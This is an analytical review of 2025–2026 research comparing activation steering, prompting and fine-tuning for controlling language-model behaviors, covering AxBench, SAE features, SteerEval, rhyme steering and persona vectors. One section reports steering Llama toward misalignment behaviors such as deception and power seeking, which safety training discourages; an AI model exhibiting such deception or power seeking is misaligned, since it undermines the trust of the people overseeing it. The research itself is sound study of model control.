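The comparison should correlate gains rather than raw scores, because concepts that appear in ordinary answers anyway would score relatively well under every method. DiffMean and SAE steering are poor candidates, since their gains would vary little if most are near zero. ReFT-r1, LoReFT and LoRA would be better choices.

### How much one concept's score is worth

AxBench scores each concept on five instructions, which is enough for an average over 500 concepts but too few to measure any one concept reliably. Each answer gets three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, so its combined score can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. A concept with one answer at 1.2 and four at 0 scores 0.24, which is almost exactly DiffMean's average.

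If steering toward a concept succeeds on 20% of instructions in the long run, then on five instructions it will fail every time with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, and succeed at least twice with probability 26%. Two equally steerable concepts could easily score 0 and 0.48, and a reader would conclude that one resists steering and the other responds to it.

Testing each concept on only five instructions lowers the observed correlation between methods. Suppose true success rates average 20% across concepts, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The variance between concepts is 0.0225, and the variance from testing on five instructions is about 0.0275, so the reliability is 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0275) = 0.45. If two methods both had this reliability and their true success rates were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would be only 0.45. Twenty instructions per concept would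 raise the reliability to 0.77.

Noise also affects the choice of steering strength, since the strength that does best on five instructions will often not be the best in general. A low score may therefore come from a weak vector or from a badly chosen strength. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) notes the same ambiguity.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* that steering at the wrong strength can remove most of its effect, although they tested other behaviors. In 18 models, they trained a constant vector for every layer to produce one of four traits, such as a pirate's voice or answers in bullet points. At the trained strength, the vectors raised the share of answers with the trait by 0.43 on average. The gain was 0.08 at half that strength and 0.14 at double. At double strength, bullet points kept 58% of their best result, while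 the pirate's voice became rarer than it was without steering.

Prompting has the opposite problem, because AxBench tried only one prompt per concept. Overall this favors steering, so it can't explain why prompting came out ahead. But when prompting fails on a particular concept, the prompt may have been a poor one, and another might work.

### Concepts that clash with the question

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* criticizes AxBench because many of its labels are narrow and unrelated to the instructions, which were sampled rather than written to test particular concepts. To get a high combined score, the model must fit an unrelated concept into an answer while keeping the answer coherent and on topic.

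Two examples from the May 2026 reply to AxBench, discussed below, illustrate this. When steered with a feature for alcohol, the model correctly answered a question about how to say "good evening" in French, then added a warning about drinking responsibly. The judge gave the answer 2 for the concept and 2 for relevance. When steered with a feature for China, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer got 2 for the concept and 0 for relevance, so its combined score was 0. The model plainly had no difficulty producing the concept of China, but it failed to do so while answering the question.

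This may be harder for a steering vector than for a prompt. A prompted model can bring in the concept where it fits the answer, but the usual steering vector applies the same push at every token. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared a model's hidden states with and without a steering prompt, and found that the prompt changed them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. A concept that scores badly under steering in AxBench may therefore respond well to steering when the question suits it.

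The judge also makes errors. Five people checked its ratings by each rating 30 answers from six methods, which is enough to measure overall agreement but far too few to find the concepts that the judge rates wrongly. In one example from the reply to AxBench, a model steered towards ornithology was asked for the history of Walt Disney. It described Disney as a plain, mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge gave the answer 0 for the concept. A rating of 2 would have made the combined score 1.2. Such mistakes probably lower steering's scores more than prompting's, because a prompted model is likely to repeat the concept's name from the prompt, while a steered model may use related words without ever naming the concept.

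### Did better SAE features make hard concepts easy?

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They thought AxBench had underrated SAEs because the features were poorly labeled. A feature that is active on texts about a topic does not necessarily make the model write about that topic, and if a label is wrong, the score for that concept will be low however well the feature steers.

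Jørgensen and Hansen used the tags that people attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, instead of labels written by a language model. The forums covered eleven subjects, from cooking and sports to physics and law. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active, then looked for features whose activity predicted a tag. They kept only tags with at least 50 posts, discarded features with little measurable effect on the model's output, and took the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum.

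They ran the test on two layers of Gemma-2-9B, with 20 instructions per pair. To steer, they fixed the chosen feature at one of 20 values between 100 and 575, selected for each pair by cross-validation. They present this as a change from AxBench, which they say used one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues write that they also chose the strength for each concept in AxBench.

SAE steering scored much higher on the Stack Exchange tags than in AxBench. On several forums it came close to the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had reported for the original AxBench concepts, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the new tags. Prompting also scored higher on the new tags than on the original concepts, and it stayed ahead of the SAEs. The new tags seem to be easier for the model, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The results therefore don't fully support the claim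 in the title, and Jørgensen and Hansen themselves say that SAE steering is still not fully competitive with prompting.

Easier labels account for only part of the improvement, because some features steer better than others whatever their labels. On the concept rating alone, most of the gap between SAE steering and prompting closed, but it remained wide for randomly chosen features with their original labels. In another test, Jørgensen and Hansen kept the original labels but used the features their procedure had selected, and these steered better than random features.

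In a control experiment, the new steering procedure gave results largely consistent with AxBench's when applied to 100 random features with the original labels. Most of the improvement therefore came from the selection and labeling of features, rather than from the larger number of instructions or the different way of steering.

These results don't show that hard concepts became easy, because Jørgensen and Hansen did not retest the original concepts, and their procedure favored features that were likely to work and tags that many people use. They suggest that such tags may stand for generally popular topics, which an SAE is more likely to learn well. Using the same approach, they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the available SAEs. Their results do show that a low SAE score in AxBench is weak evidence about the concept in the feature's label, because the feature might produce something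 else.

### Do steering methods fail on the same concepts?

A few later papers use AxBench's scoring or concepts and report results for individual behaviors. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steers answers towards the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that teachers use. Its new method scored 1.399 on "Evaluate" and 0.950 on "Understand", but every method scored below 0.51 on "Remember". The paper attributes this to the model's strong habit of elaborating, since "Remember" calls for short factual answers. All the methods compared steer activations, so although the behavior itself seems hard to elicit, a simple instruction to be brief might have worked.

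Evidence also suggests that which concepts are hard to steer depends on the method. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* includes a test on 50 AxBench concepts that kept a concept only if every method's steered text reached a minimum quality on every model. As the minimum rose, the number of concepts fell from 50 to 45, 32, 11 and finally zero, and different methods missed the minimum on different concepts. For two methods, the average gain rose when the list shrank, because they had handled the excluded concepts badly.

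This suggests that part of the difficulty comes from the particular combination of method and concept. How large a part is unclear, because some disagreement would appear by chance, and the published averages don't separate chance disagreement from the effect of the combination.

### Where the ranking stands in 2026

By April 2026, prompting no longer ranked first among steering methods on Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, a web page that covers both detection and steering. The page gives a steering score for each layer, and the table below averages these scores by model. The page labels them as win rates, but several are above 1, and they match the combined scores in AxBench.

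| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer (layer 20 only) | 0.74 | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| RePS | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| SAE, filtered | – | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| DiffMean | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

HyperSteer is a network that generates a steering vector from a description of the concept. Its average of 0.917 covers only two of the four settings. Prompting averages 0.903 on the same two, so HyperSteer leads by just 0.014. More notably, HyperSteer improved with model size about as much as prompting did, unlike the older steering methods.

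RePS trains its steering vector on preferences between pairs of answers. It beat prompting only at the earlier layer of the smaller model (0.756 against 0.698) and lost clearly in the other three settings. The filtered SAE score is close to three times the original at layer 20 of the larger model (0.546 against 0.191) and more than three times at layer 31. Choosing better features made a large difference, as it did in the work of Jørgensen and Hansen. If the filter also removed concepts that had no good feature, some of the increase comes from testing on fewer, easier concepts.

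DiffMean has the best average score on the page for detecting concepts in text but ranks far down the list for steering. Its vectors evidently contain information about the concepts, so its low steering scores do not mean that the model fails to represent them.

Heyman and Vandeputte went further in imitating prompts. Their method replaces h + α·v with

h + α·λ(h)·v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

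The vector v, the weights w and the number b are trained on answers the model gave when prompted for the concept. The factor λ(h) depends on the hidden state, so the intervention can be strong at one token and zero at the next. Heyman and Vandeputte report that this method beat prompting on AxBench at layer 20 of both models, with some loss of relevance on the smaller one. A-PSR, the version that acts at all layers, was the strongest steering method in the later tests by Yang and colleagues.

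A trained constant vector can also come close to fine-tuning. Gröger and colleagues trained one vector per layer on 500 AxBench concepts with Gemma-2-2B, and LoRA on the same concepts. The vectors scored 0.867 and LoRA scored 0.914. These scores don't belong in the ranking above because the protocol was different, but the vectors reached 95% of LoRA's score, while DiffMean reached only 39% of LoRA's score in the original benchmark. So for most of these concepts, some constant vector would probably work even if DiffMean does poorly.

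## Are exact wording and format harder for steering than for prompting?

Exact wording is much harder for steering than for prompting, at least with difference-in-means vectors. Results for formats vary more. Steering produces bullet points and capitalized words easily but does poorly at rhyme and screenplays. AxBench's averages can't show these differences because they mix concepts of every kind. Three studies from 2026 are more helpful because they group or rank behaviors, but only one also tested prompting and none tested fine-tuning.

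### One aim at three levels of detail

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that specifies the same behavior at three levels of detail. Level 1 is a general aim, such as expressing enthusiasm. Level 2 adds a way to do it, such as celebratory emphasis. Level 3 requires an exact feature that anyone can check, such as the word "hooray". In another example, the three levels are autonomy, self-directed choice, and the word "self-authored".

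The test covers 72 concepts, with eight at each level in each of three domains (language features, sentiment and personality). Each concept has 70 questions for building vectors, 5 for choosing the steering strength and 30 for testing. A language model rewrote the questions to encourage something other than the concept. For the concept of pride, for example, a question about how someone achieved success becomes one about who supported them. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 4 for the concept, the instruction and fluency, and the combined score is again the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

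The table shows combined scores on Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three domains.

| Method | Level 1: aim | Level 2: manner | Level 3: exact feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

These averages come from the paper's main results table. The averages in its text are slightly lower for steering, such as 2.76 for DiffMean at level 1 and 1.72 for RePS at level 3. They apparently include a fourth domain, reasoning patterns, which the main table leaves out.

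DiffMean does as well as prompting on general aims but has almost no effect on exact features, which prompting handles well. The other two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, show the same pattern. At level 3, DiffMean scored 0.14 on Qwen and 0.16 on Llama, while the plain prompt scored 3.11 and 2.72. The prompt's only weak score was 2.10, on Llama's exact language features. Adding three examples raised that to 3.15, so the prompt was probably the problem.

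At level 1, DiffMean put more of the concept into Gemma's answers than the prompt did (concept ratings of 3.02 and 2.66). It lost this advantage in the combined score because the steered answers followed the question less closely.

The score of RePS, the trained vector, falls from 3.02 at level 1 to 1.92 at level 3, but the unsteered score falls by about as much, so the gain from RePS barely changes, from 1.83 to 1.85. RePS had more room to improve at level 3, so the similar gain doesn't show that exact features are equally easy for it. Still, exact features clearly do not resist every steering vector. Between the same levels, the gain from DiffMean drops from 1.81 to 0.02, and the gain from the plain prompt rises from 1.77 to 3.05.

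Across all nine combinations of domain and level, the correlation between the gains from prompting and DiffMean on Gemma is −0.67. Across the six at levels 1 and 2, it is +0.72. Both figures are rough. Prompting scored close to 3 everywhere, so its gain mostly reflects how low the unsteered score was, and both methods' gains subtract that same score. But the change of sign shows how much the answer to the report's question can depend on which behaviors a benchmark includes. A benchmark with only general aims would suggest that prompting and steering have similar hard cases, but adding exact words would suggest the opposite.

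### Did DiffMean get a fair chance?

DiffMean's near-zero scores come mostly from models that were barely steered. On Gemma, the search for the best strength chose 1, the lowest value it ever chose, for 18 of the 24 concepts at level 3 and for none of the 48 concepts at levels 1 and 2. Probably no strength produced the required feature on the five validation questions, so every strength scored about zero and the scores gave no basis for choosing among them. This would also explain why DiffMean did so little damage at level 3, where the answers followed instructions and read about as well as unsteered ones.

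The scores alone can't rule out that stronger steering would have worked. But the case study in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* makes this unlikely, because the concept rating often stayed low even when stronger steering had started to damage the answers.

Rarity is a bigger problem for interpreting the result. The instructions for generating level 3 concepts required features that were unlikely to appear unrequested, so going from level 1 to level 3 makes the target both more exact and much rarer. In unsteered answers, enthusiasm already scored well above zero, while "hooray" essentially never appeared. The instructions also called for about a quarter of the features to be rare words, a fifth to be formatting, and the rest to be punctuation, numbers, lengths, names and the like. The level 3 average therefore can't separate wording from format.

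Errors by the judge probably don't explain this result. On a sample of 432 answers, its concept ratings correlated 0.95 with human ratings at level 3, compared with about 0.83 at the other levels. Agreement was high partly because it is easy to check whether a word is present, which also makes the judge unlikely to have missed many successes.

### Surface features in a larger set of concepts

Fan and colleagues also sorted the 150 concepts in ASTEER, their collection of 1.4 million steered answers, into three groups of 50. The first group is surface features, such as emojis, uppercase and bold text. The second is discourse features, such as asking a clarifying question or giving a warning. The third covers personas, topics and overall framing, such as answering as a lawyer would. For steering with DiffMean vectors, the table gives the percentage of answers that showed the concept and still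 answered the question.

| Model | Surface | Discourse | Persona, topic, framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |

Steering produced surface features about half as often as the others. The pattern was the same on all three models with vectors from a linear classifier, which learns to separate answers with the concept from answers without it.

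These percentages pool results from all the steering strengths, including many that were far too weak or too strong. Fan and colleagues tried 45 strengths with DiffMean. A feature that worked on every prompt at 5 of them and failed at the other 40 would score 11%, close to the average for surface features. A low percentage may mean that a feature works only within a narrow range of strengths, which a developer could find by tuning.

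The surface group is also very mixed. At least seven of its concepts apply to the whole answer, such as uppercase, Japanese or no punctuation. At least 13 others specify how the answer begins or ends, or require an exact count, such as three bullet points or two sentences. Fan and colleagues describe three bullet points as seemingly impossible to steer and say they kept such cases deliberately. A group average of 12% could hide a large difference between uppercase and three bullet points.

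ASTEER has no prompting results, so it can't show whether surface features are harder for steering than for prompting. An older study, *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), partly fills this gap. It tested instructions about format, length and wording on four models of up to 9 billion parameters. The format tests included JSON, lowercase, quotation marks around the answer and answers in a given language. A program checked the results, which avoided errors from a judge model.

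They built difference-in-means vectors from the last token of requests with and without the instruction, and rescaled each one to a vector u of length 1. At each token they then added c·u, where

c = z̄ − x·u

Here x is the current hidden state and z̄ is the average position along u when the instruction is in the prompt. If that average is 5 and the current state is at 2, the method adds 3. This brings every token to the same level along u, so format instructions don't require a search for the steering strength.

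The models met about 10% of the format requirements by accident. Steering raised this to about 30%, while putting the instruction in the prompt raised it to between 60% and 90%, depending on the model. The steering average includes some instructions for which Stolfo and colleagues applied no steering, because no layer helped on their validation questions. Overall, format requirements were harder to meet with these vectors than with a prompt. But steering significantly improved compliance with some formats, including lowercase on Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft.

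### Bullet points are easy and rhyme is hard

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward 36 writing-style preferences from a benchmark for personalized writing. Bullet points and capital letters were among the easiest to steer, which suggests that being a surface feature does not by itself make a behavior hard to steer.

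They used persona vectors, which are difference-in-means vectors built from a model's answers under prompts that ask for a trait and prompts that tell it to avoid the trait. For each trait, they tried two layers and strengths from 1 to 5, then searched in steps of 0.1 around the best strength. Among the settings whose answers averaged at least 75 out of 100 for coherence, they kept the one that produced the strongest trait. The tuning used only five questions per combination, so the exact ranking is probably noisy.

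Six traits were in the top ten on both models, and six were in the bottom ten on both:

| Easy to steer on both models | Hard to steer on both models |
|---|---|
| Bullet points | Rhyme |
| Capitals for emphasis | Screenplay |
| Step-by-step structure | Questions and answers |
| Rhetorical questions | Conditional expressions |
| Formal tone | Third-person narrative |
| Informal tone | Tweet style |

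Other traits depended on the model. Emojis were easy for Qwen and onomatopoeia for Llama, but neither was easy for both.

Subbiah and colleagues did not compare steering with prompting either, but how they built their vectors provides some indirect evidence. They kept a prompted answer as a positive example only if the judge gave it more than 50 out of 100 for the trait. Since they obtained vectors for all the traits, prompting must have produced each of them at least some of the time, including rhyme and screenplays. They do not report how often it did, so this evidence is far weaker than the comparison in SteerEval.

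How hard a trait was to steer also depended on what the model was writing. When Subbiah and colleagues moved from short general questions to summaries and emails, tweet style, which had been one of the hardest traits, increased markedly on both models. Header structure and second-person narrative weakened on both. A different judge scored these tasks on a different scale, so some of the change may come from the scoring. Even so, the results don't support the conclusion that tweet style resists steering in general.

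### A constant tendency or a rule for particular places

A distinction between constant tendencies and rules about particular places or numbers fits all three studies better than the division between surface and abstract features. That division fits SteerEval and ASTEER but not the list above, where bullet points and capitals are easy and a whole genre, the screenplay, is hard. A model can show a tendency in the same way throughout an answer, whereas a rule might require a word to appear once, a rhyme at the end of each line, or exactly three bullet points. Adding the same vector at every token suits a tendency but can't target the places where a rule applies. This is an interpretation, and none of the studies tested it directly. Subbiah and colleagues suggest something similar when they note that their hardest traits don't affect all parts of the text equally.

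It is hard to make a word appear exactly once by raising its probability equally at every position. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, "hooray" is a single token, and the vector raises its probability to 1% at every position. If the positions were independent, 37% of answers would lack the word, 37% would contain it once and 26% would contain it at least twice. Raising the probability to 3% would leave only 5% of answers without the word, but 81% would contain it at least twice. Enthusiasm doesn't have this problem, because a mild preference for warm words at every position already makes an answer enthusiastic.

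A real model conditions on its earlier output and can avoid repeating itself, so the calculation overstates the problem. But the RePS results are consistent with the calculation. At level 3, where RePS did produce many of the required features, Gemma's fluency rating fell from 3.68 to 3.03. Prompting produced more of these features and left fluency almost unchanged at 3.70.

Rhyming experiments give more direct evidence that it matters where the steering vector is added. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) built difference-in-means vectors between prompts with different rhyme schemes, then added them at the last word of a line or at the line break after it. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, steering worked at the last word in every layer tested, but at the line break the effect was no larger than noise. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the last word worked in the early layers. Around layer 30 its effect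 dropped sharply, and steering at the line break began to produce the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time. *What's the plan?* (2026) also steers rhymes, and interprets the steering as replacing the features of the rhyme the model had planned.

So a simple vector can control rhyme if applied at the right token and layer. But these experiments changed one rhyme to another in text that was already verse, while Subbiah and colleagues wanted rhyme in answers to ordinary questions. The rhyme-changing experiments also used models several times larger.

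Prompting avoids the problem because its effect differs from token to token, as Heyman and Vandeputte found. But in one of their examples, the prompt asked for sycophancy, which seems to be a general tendency, and its effect was still very uneven. An uneven effect under prompting therefore doesn't mean that a constant vector will fail. That probably depends on whether the extra push does harm at the other tokens, as an extra "hooray" in the middle of a sentence would but a little extra flattery wouldn't.

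Some results don't fit the distinction well. Third-person narrative applies throughout an answer but was hard to steer on both models. In reasoning patterns, the domain missing from SteerEval's main table, DiffMean scored only 2.04 on Gemma for general aims such as reasoning deductively, compared with 3.08 for the prompt. If deduction counts as a rule about places because it needs premises first and then a conclusion, almost any behavior could count as one.

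The main alternative explanation is that some features are harder to steer toward because they are rare. Chat models very often use bullet points, step-by-step structure and a formal tone, and Subbiah and colleagues also point out that the easiest traits follow common habits of language models. A common feature needs a smaller relative increase in probability. If "hooray" starts at one in a million per token, getting it to 1% means multiplying its probability by 10,000, whereas tripling the probability of a common warm word might be enough to make an answer sound enthusiastic. Lowercase is evidence against rarity being the whole explanation, since chat models hardly ever write entirely in lowercase and steering still helped.

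ASTEER contains the concepts needed to separate the two explanations. Answering entirely in uppercase is rare but requires the same tendency throughout, while "Let me know if you have any questions" is a common phrase that belongs only at the end. If position is the main difficulty, steering for uppercase should succeed on more prompts than steering for the closing phrase, with each at its best strength. If rarity is the main difficulty, the reverse should hold.

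## Do personality traits and roles resist the same methods?

Steering vectors bring out personality traits about as well as prompts do, and better in some tests. They do much worse than prompts when the target is a particular person, such as Marie Curie. Only one of the studies below also reports results for fine-tuning, and those results depend on the test at least as much as on the trait.

### Building a persona vector

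Much of this work uses persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, build them in four steps:

1. They describe a trait and write two system prompts, one that asks for the trait and one that asks for its absence. They also write 40 questions that give the trait a chance to appear. For neuroticism, one question is how much someone should worry about a social interaction that felt slightly off.
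2. The model answers the questions under both prompts.
3. For each answer, they average the hidden states at one layer over all the answer's tokens.
4. They take the mean over the answers with the trait and subtract the mean over the answers without it.

To steer, they remove the system prompts and add the vector at the same layer, at strengths up to 2.5.

Persona vectors should work better in free text than the Llama 2 study's vectors, because they come from whole written answers rather than single letters.

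But persona vectors also depend on prompting. If the model ignores or refuses the prompt that asks for the trait, the two sets of answers barely differ and there is nothing useful to subtract. A trait that resists prompting will then seem to resist steering too, even if the model represents it well. With persona vectors, the measured correlation between prompting and steering across traits will therefore tend to be too high.

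### Fifty behaviors on one model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built persona vectors for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviors fall into five categories:

- the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism;
- misalignment behaviors, such as deception and power seeking;
- persona archetypes, such as pirates and vegan advocates;
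- public figures, such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing;
- style cues, such as capital letters and double spacing.

Each behavior had 200 examples, made by combining five positive and five negative prompts with 20 questions, and the hidden states came from layer 15. The prompt compared with steering was a single sentence telling the model who it was, followed by the question. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each answer showed the behavior, from 0 to 100.

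| Category | Prompting | Steering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 | +2.9 |
| Misalignment behaviors | 69.4 | 71.3 | +1.9 |
| Persona archetypes | 88.7 | 67.1 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | 89.1 | 51.4 | −37.7 |

Prompting scored lowest on misalignment behaviors, which safety training discourages, and about equally well on the other three categories. Steering scored lowest on public figures, where prompting scored highest.

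Among style cues, steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters. Subbiah and colleagues tuned the layer and strength for each style and found capitals for emphasis among the easiest styles to steer on the same model.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering changes a model's dispositions but does not supply knowledge. On this view, neuroticism is a general tendency that one direction can strengthen, while playing Marie Curie requires facts about her life and work. They think playing a pirate also depends partly on knowledge, because it requires a special vocabulary.

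### Do vectors fail for lack of knowledge?

A model that can play Marie Curie when prompted already contains the relevant facts, so the persona vector would only have to elicit them. The vector may fail because it averages over answers to 20 questions. The facts differ from answer to answer and may largely cancel out, leaving only what the answers share, such as a formal tone or an interest in science. This explanation is plausible, but Bas and Novak did not test it. They rated each answer for the role as a whole and did not count correct facts separately, so a low score could also come from the wrong voice or garbled text.

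Steering often produced garbled text. Steered answers averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for a prompted GPT-4 model. As a model's answers become less coherent, it will probably fail to impersonate a scientist before it fails to sound anxious. If these averages include the strongest steering settings, better tuning might make steering work for some of the roles.

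Incoherence may also have inflated some scores. Steering raised hallucination by more than 60 points relative to prompting, the most striking result for any single behavior. But some of that increase may be mistakes caused by disturbing the hidden states, as in Raj's open-ended test. Hallucination may also account for steering's whole lead on misalignment behaviors, which was only 1.9 overall. If the 60 points are relative to the Llama prompts in the table, steering must have done worse than prompting, on average, on the rest of the category.

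A more serious problem is that two of Bas and Novak's experiments gave conflicting results. When they varied the steering strength from 1 to 20, archetypes and style cues reached the highest scores, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. But in the main comparison, personality traits scored 24 points higher than archetypes. Whether dispositions are easier to steer than roles therefore depends on which experiment one trusts. Public figures scored lowest in both, so that finding is more secure.

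Outside evidence also suggests that a vector can supply the knowledge needed to play an archetype. Gröger and colleagues trained constant vectors that gave models a pirate's voice, so adding a fixed direction at each layer can produce the vocabulary. Nobody seems to have tried this with a specific person such as Marie Curie. Vectors that imitate how a prompt's effect varies from token to token could also be tried on her.

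Bas and Novak used only layer 15 and acknowledge that other layers might suit the categories that seem unsteerable. Layer 15 is probably a reasonable choice for general tendencies. A later study, discussed below, steered the instruction-tuned version of the same model towards emotions, and most layers between 8 and 17 worked well in free text. But the layers that work well for emotions may not be the best ones for a person's biography.

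The near-tie on personality traits is hard to interpret for a different reason. Bas and Novak do not report scores without steering or prompting, so their results don't show how much either method raised the scores. Chat models tend to be agreeable and open to ideas anyway, so Llama may have scored high on several of the five traits from the start.

It is also unclear which model was prompted. The methods section lists Llama 3.1 8B, but a figure caption lists Llama 2 70B. If the caption is right, part of the gap on public figures could come from a larger model knowing more about them.

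### A possible correlation across the fifty behaviors

Bas and Novak asked whether behaviors with a larger gap between positive and negative examples are easier to steer. Across the 50 behaviors, the correlation between the gap and the steering score was −0.045, which gives a 95% interval from −0.32 to 0.24.

The paper describes the gap both as a difference in activations and as a difference in how strongly the examples express the trait. If the second description is correct, the gap measures how well prompting works, because the positive and negative examples come from opposite prompts. The result would then mean that behaviors that respond strongly to prompts are no easier to steer than the rest. This would be the largest direct test so far of whether steering and prompting have difficulty with the same behaviors, and it would rule out anything stronger than a weak positive correlation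 in the measured scores. However, the test uses raw steering scores instead of gains, all from one layer, and noise or a ceiling in either measure would push the correlation towards zero.

Bas and Novak say in their methods that they compared fine-tuning with two other approaches, but they publish no scores for fine-tuning. Their study therefore provides no evidence about whether roles or traits resist it.

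### The Big Five with all three methods

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) ran activation steering, prompting and fine-tuning in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*. They tested four open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on emotions, and steered towards and away from each of the Big Five traits. They adjusted each method to cover the widest range it could without damaging text quality.

Their prompts named the trait, added a few example statements, or worked the examples into a descriptive paragraph. They computed steering vectors as a difference in means or took them from a linear classifier, and added them at every layer or at a few middle layers. For fine-tuning, they trained LoRA weights with supervised fine-tuning and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make one more likely relative to the other.

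They measured each trait with three tests:

- a personality questionnaire, on which the model rates how accurately a statement describes it;
- TRAIT, a set of everyday situations in which the model gives advice in one sentence and a judge model rates the trait from 1 to 5;
- free essays, which a classifier scores for each trait.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues published the trait scores as charts and described the main patterns in words. The table summarizes their description.

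| Trait | Prompting | Vector at middle layers | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Strong; nearly every TRAIT answer rated 5 | Equal to the best prompt or better on TRAIT and essays | Weak on TRAIT and essays |
| Agreeableness | Weak on TRAIT | Weak on the questionnaire | Weak on the questionnaire |
| Neuroticism | Weak on TRAIT | No specific problem reported | No specific problem reported |
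| Openness | Weak on essays | Weak on essays | Weak on essays |
| Conscientiousness | No specific problem reported | No specific problem reported | No specific problem reported |

Banayeeanzade and colleagues report difficulty with all three methods only for agreeableness and openness. For agreeableness, the difficulty appeared on different tests. Prompts had trouble on TRAIT, while vectors and fine-tuning had trouble on the questionnaire, where prompts did best overall. The vector made the model's tone warmer, but the model did not consistently endorse statements about helping or cooperating with others. For openness, all three methods had trouble on the essays, which they attribute to a ceiling effect because the models already write in an open, exploratory way.

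The results for fine-tuning on extraversion are inconsistent. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call fine-tuning strong on the questionnaire in their main results, but notably weak there in one passage of the appendix.

Fine-tuning may have had weak effects on TRAIT and essays because of its training examples. For personality, the model learned to answer yes or no to statements such as "I hate new ideas and artistic things." This is much more like taking a questionnaire than giving advice or writing an essay. Panickssery and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they trained Llama 2 on the letters of multiple-choice answers.

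The experiments with emotions show how much the training data matters. Fine-tuning on sentences rewritten in an emotional tone produced the target emotion in 71.9% of open-ended answers. With the same learning rate and number of steps, fine-tuning on first-person descriptions of feelings produced it in 5.5%. A researcher with only the second dataset would have concluded that emotions resist fine-tuning.

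This study also compares the three methods numerically, but only for emotions. The table shows results for the best version of each method on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over emotions. In the self-report test, the model picks its current emotion from a list.

| Method | Open-ended answers with the emotion | Correct self-reports | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
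| Prompt without examples | 77.5% | 100% | 4.8 |
| Difference-in-means vector, layers 16 and 17 | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 |

In open-ended answers, the steering vector, supervised fine-tuning and the simpler prompt scored almost the same, so on average emotions do not seem to resist any of the three methods. The low self-report scores for fine-tuning are weak evidence of resistance, because a prompted model can copy the name of the emotion from its prompt, while a fine-tuned model has to describe a tendency it acquired in training. Stronger steering at every layer raised the open-ended score to 92.4%, above any prompt, but reduced fluency to 2.4.

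### Is the trait hard, or the test?

Agreeableness and neuroticism scores on TRAIT were hard to shift, even with strong prompts. Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest that training has made chat models very agreeable and not at all neurotic, which is consistent with the models' unsteered scores.

That explanation covers both a ceiling effect when the aim is a more agreeable model and resistance from training when the aim is a disagreeable or neurotic one. Separating these problems would require scoring each direction of change separately.

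TRAIT itself probably makes neuroticism hard to show. One question describes someone who has lost their keys before an important meeting and asks for exactly one brief sentence on how to get there on time. Almost any useful answer will sound calm. The examples that Banayeeanzade and colleagues print show the same problem for agreeableness. Asked about a teammate who was not doing his share, the unsteered model recommended a direct private conversation, and the model steered towards low agreeableness gave nearly the same advice.

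Evidence from Zeng and colleagues also suggests that the test explains neuroticism's apparent resistance. When they steered Qwen3-8B and asked it questions that invite worry, such as one about an awkward social interaction, neuroticism was among the traits that increased most. They used a different model and a different kind of vector, so the comparison is loose. Still, a trait that increases so readily in one setting is unlikely to be hard to produce in general.

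For agreeableness, the trait seems to matter more than the test. The difficulty appeared on two tests and with all three methods, which fits a high starting level better than a flaw in one test. The essays cannot settle this because the classifier that scored them was only 60.8% accurate at choosing between two labels.

### Does prompting really beat steering on personality?

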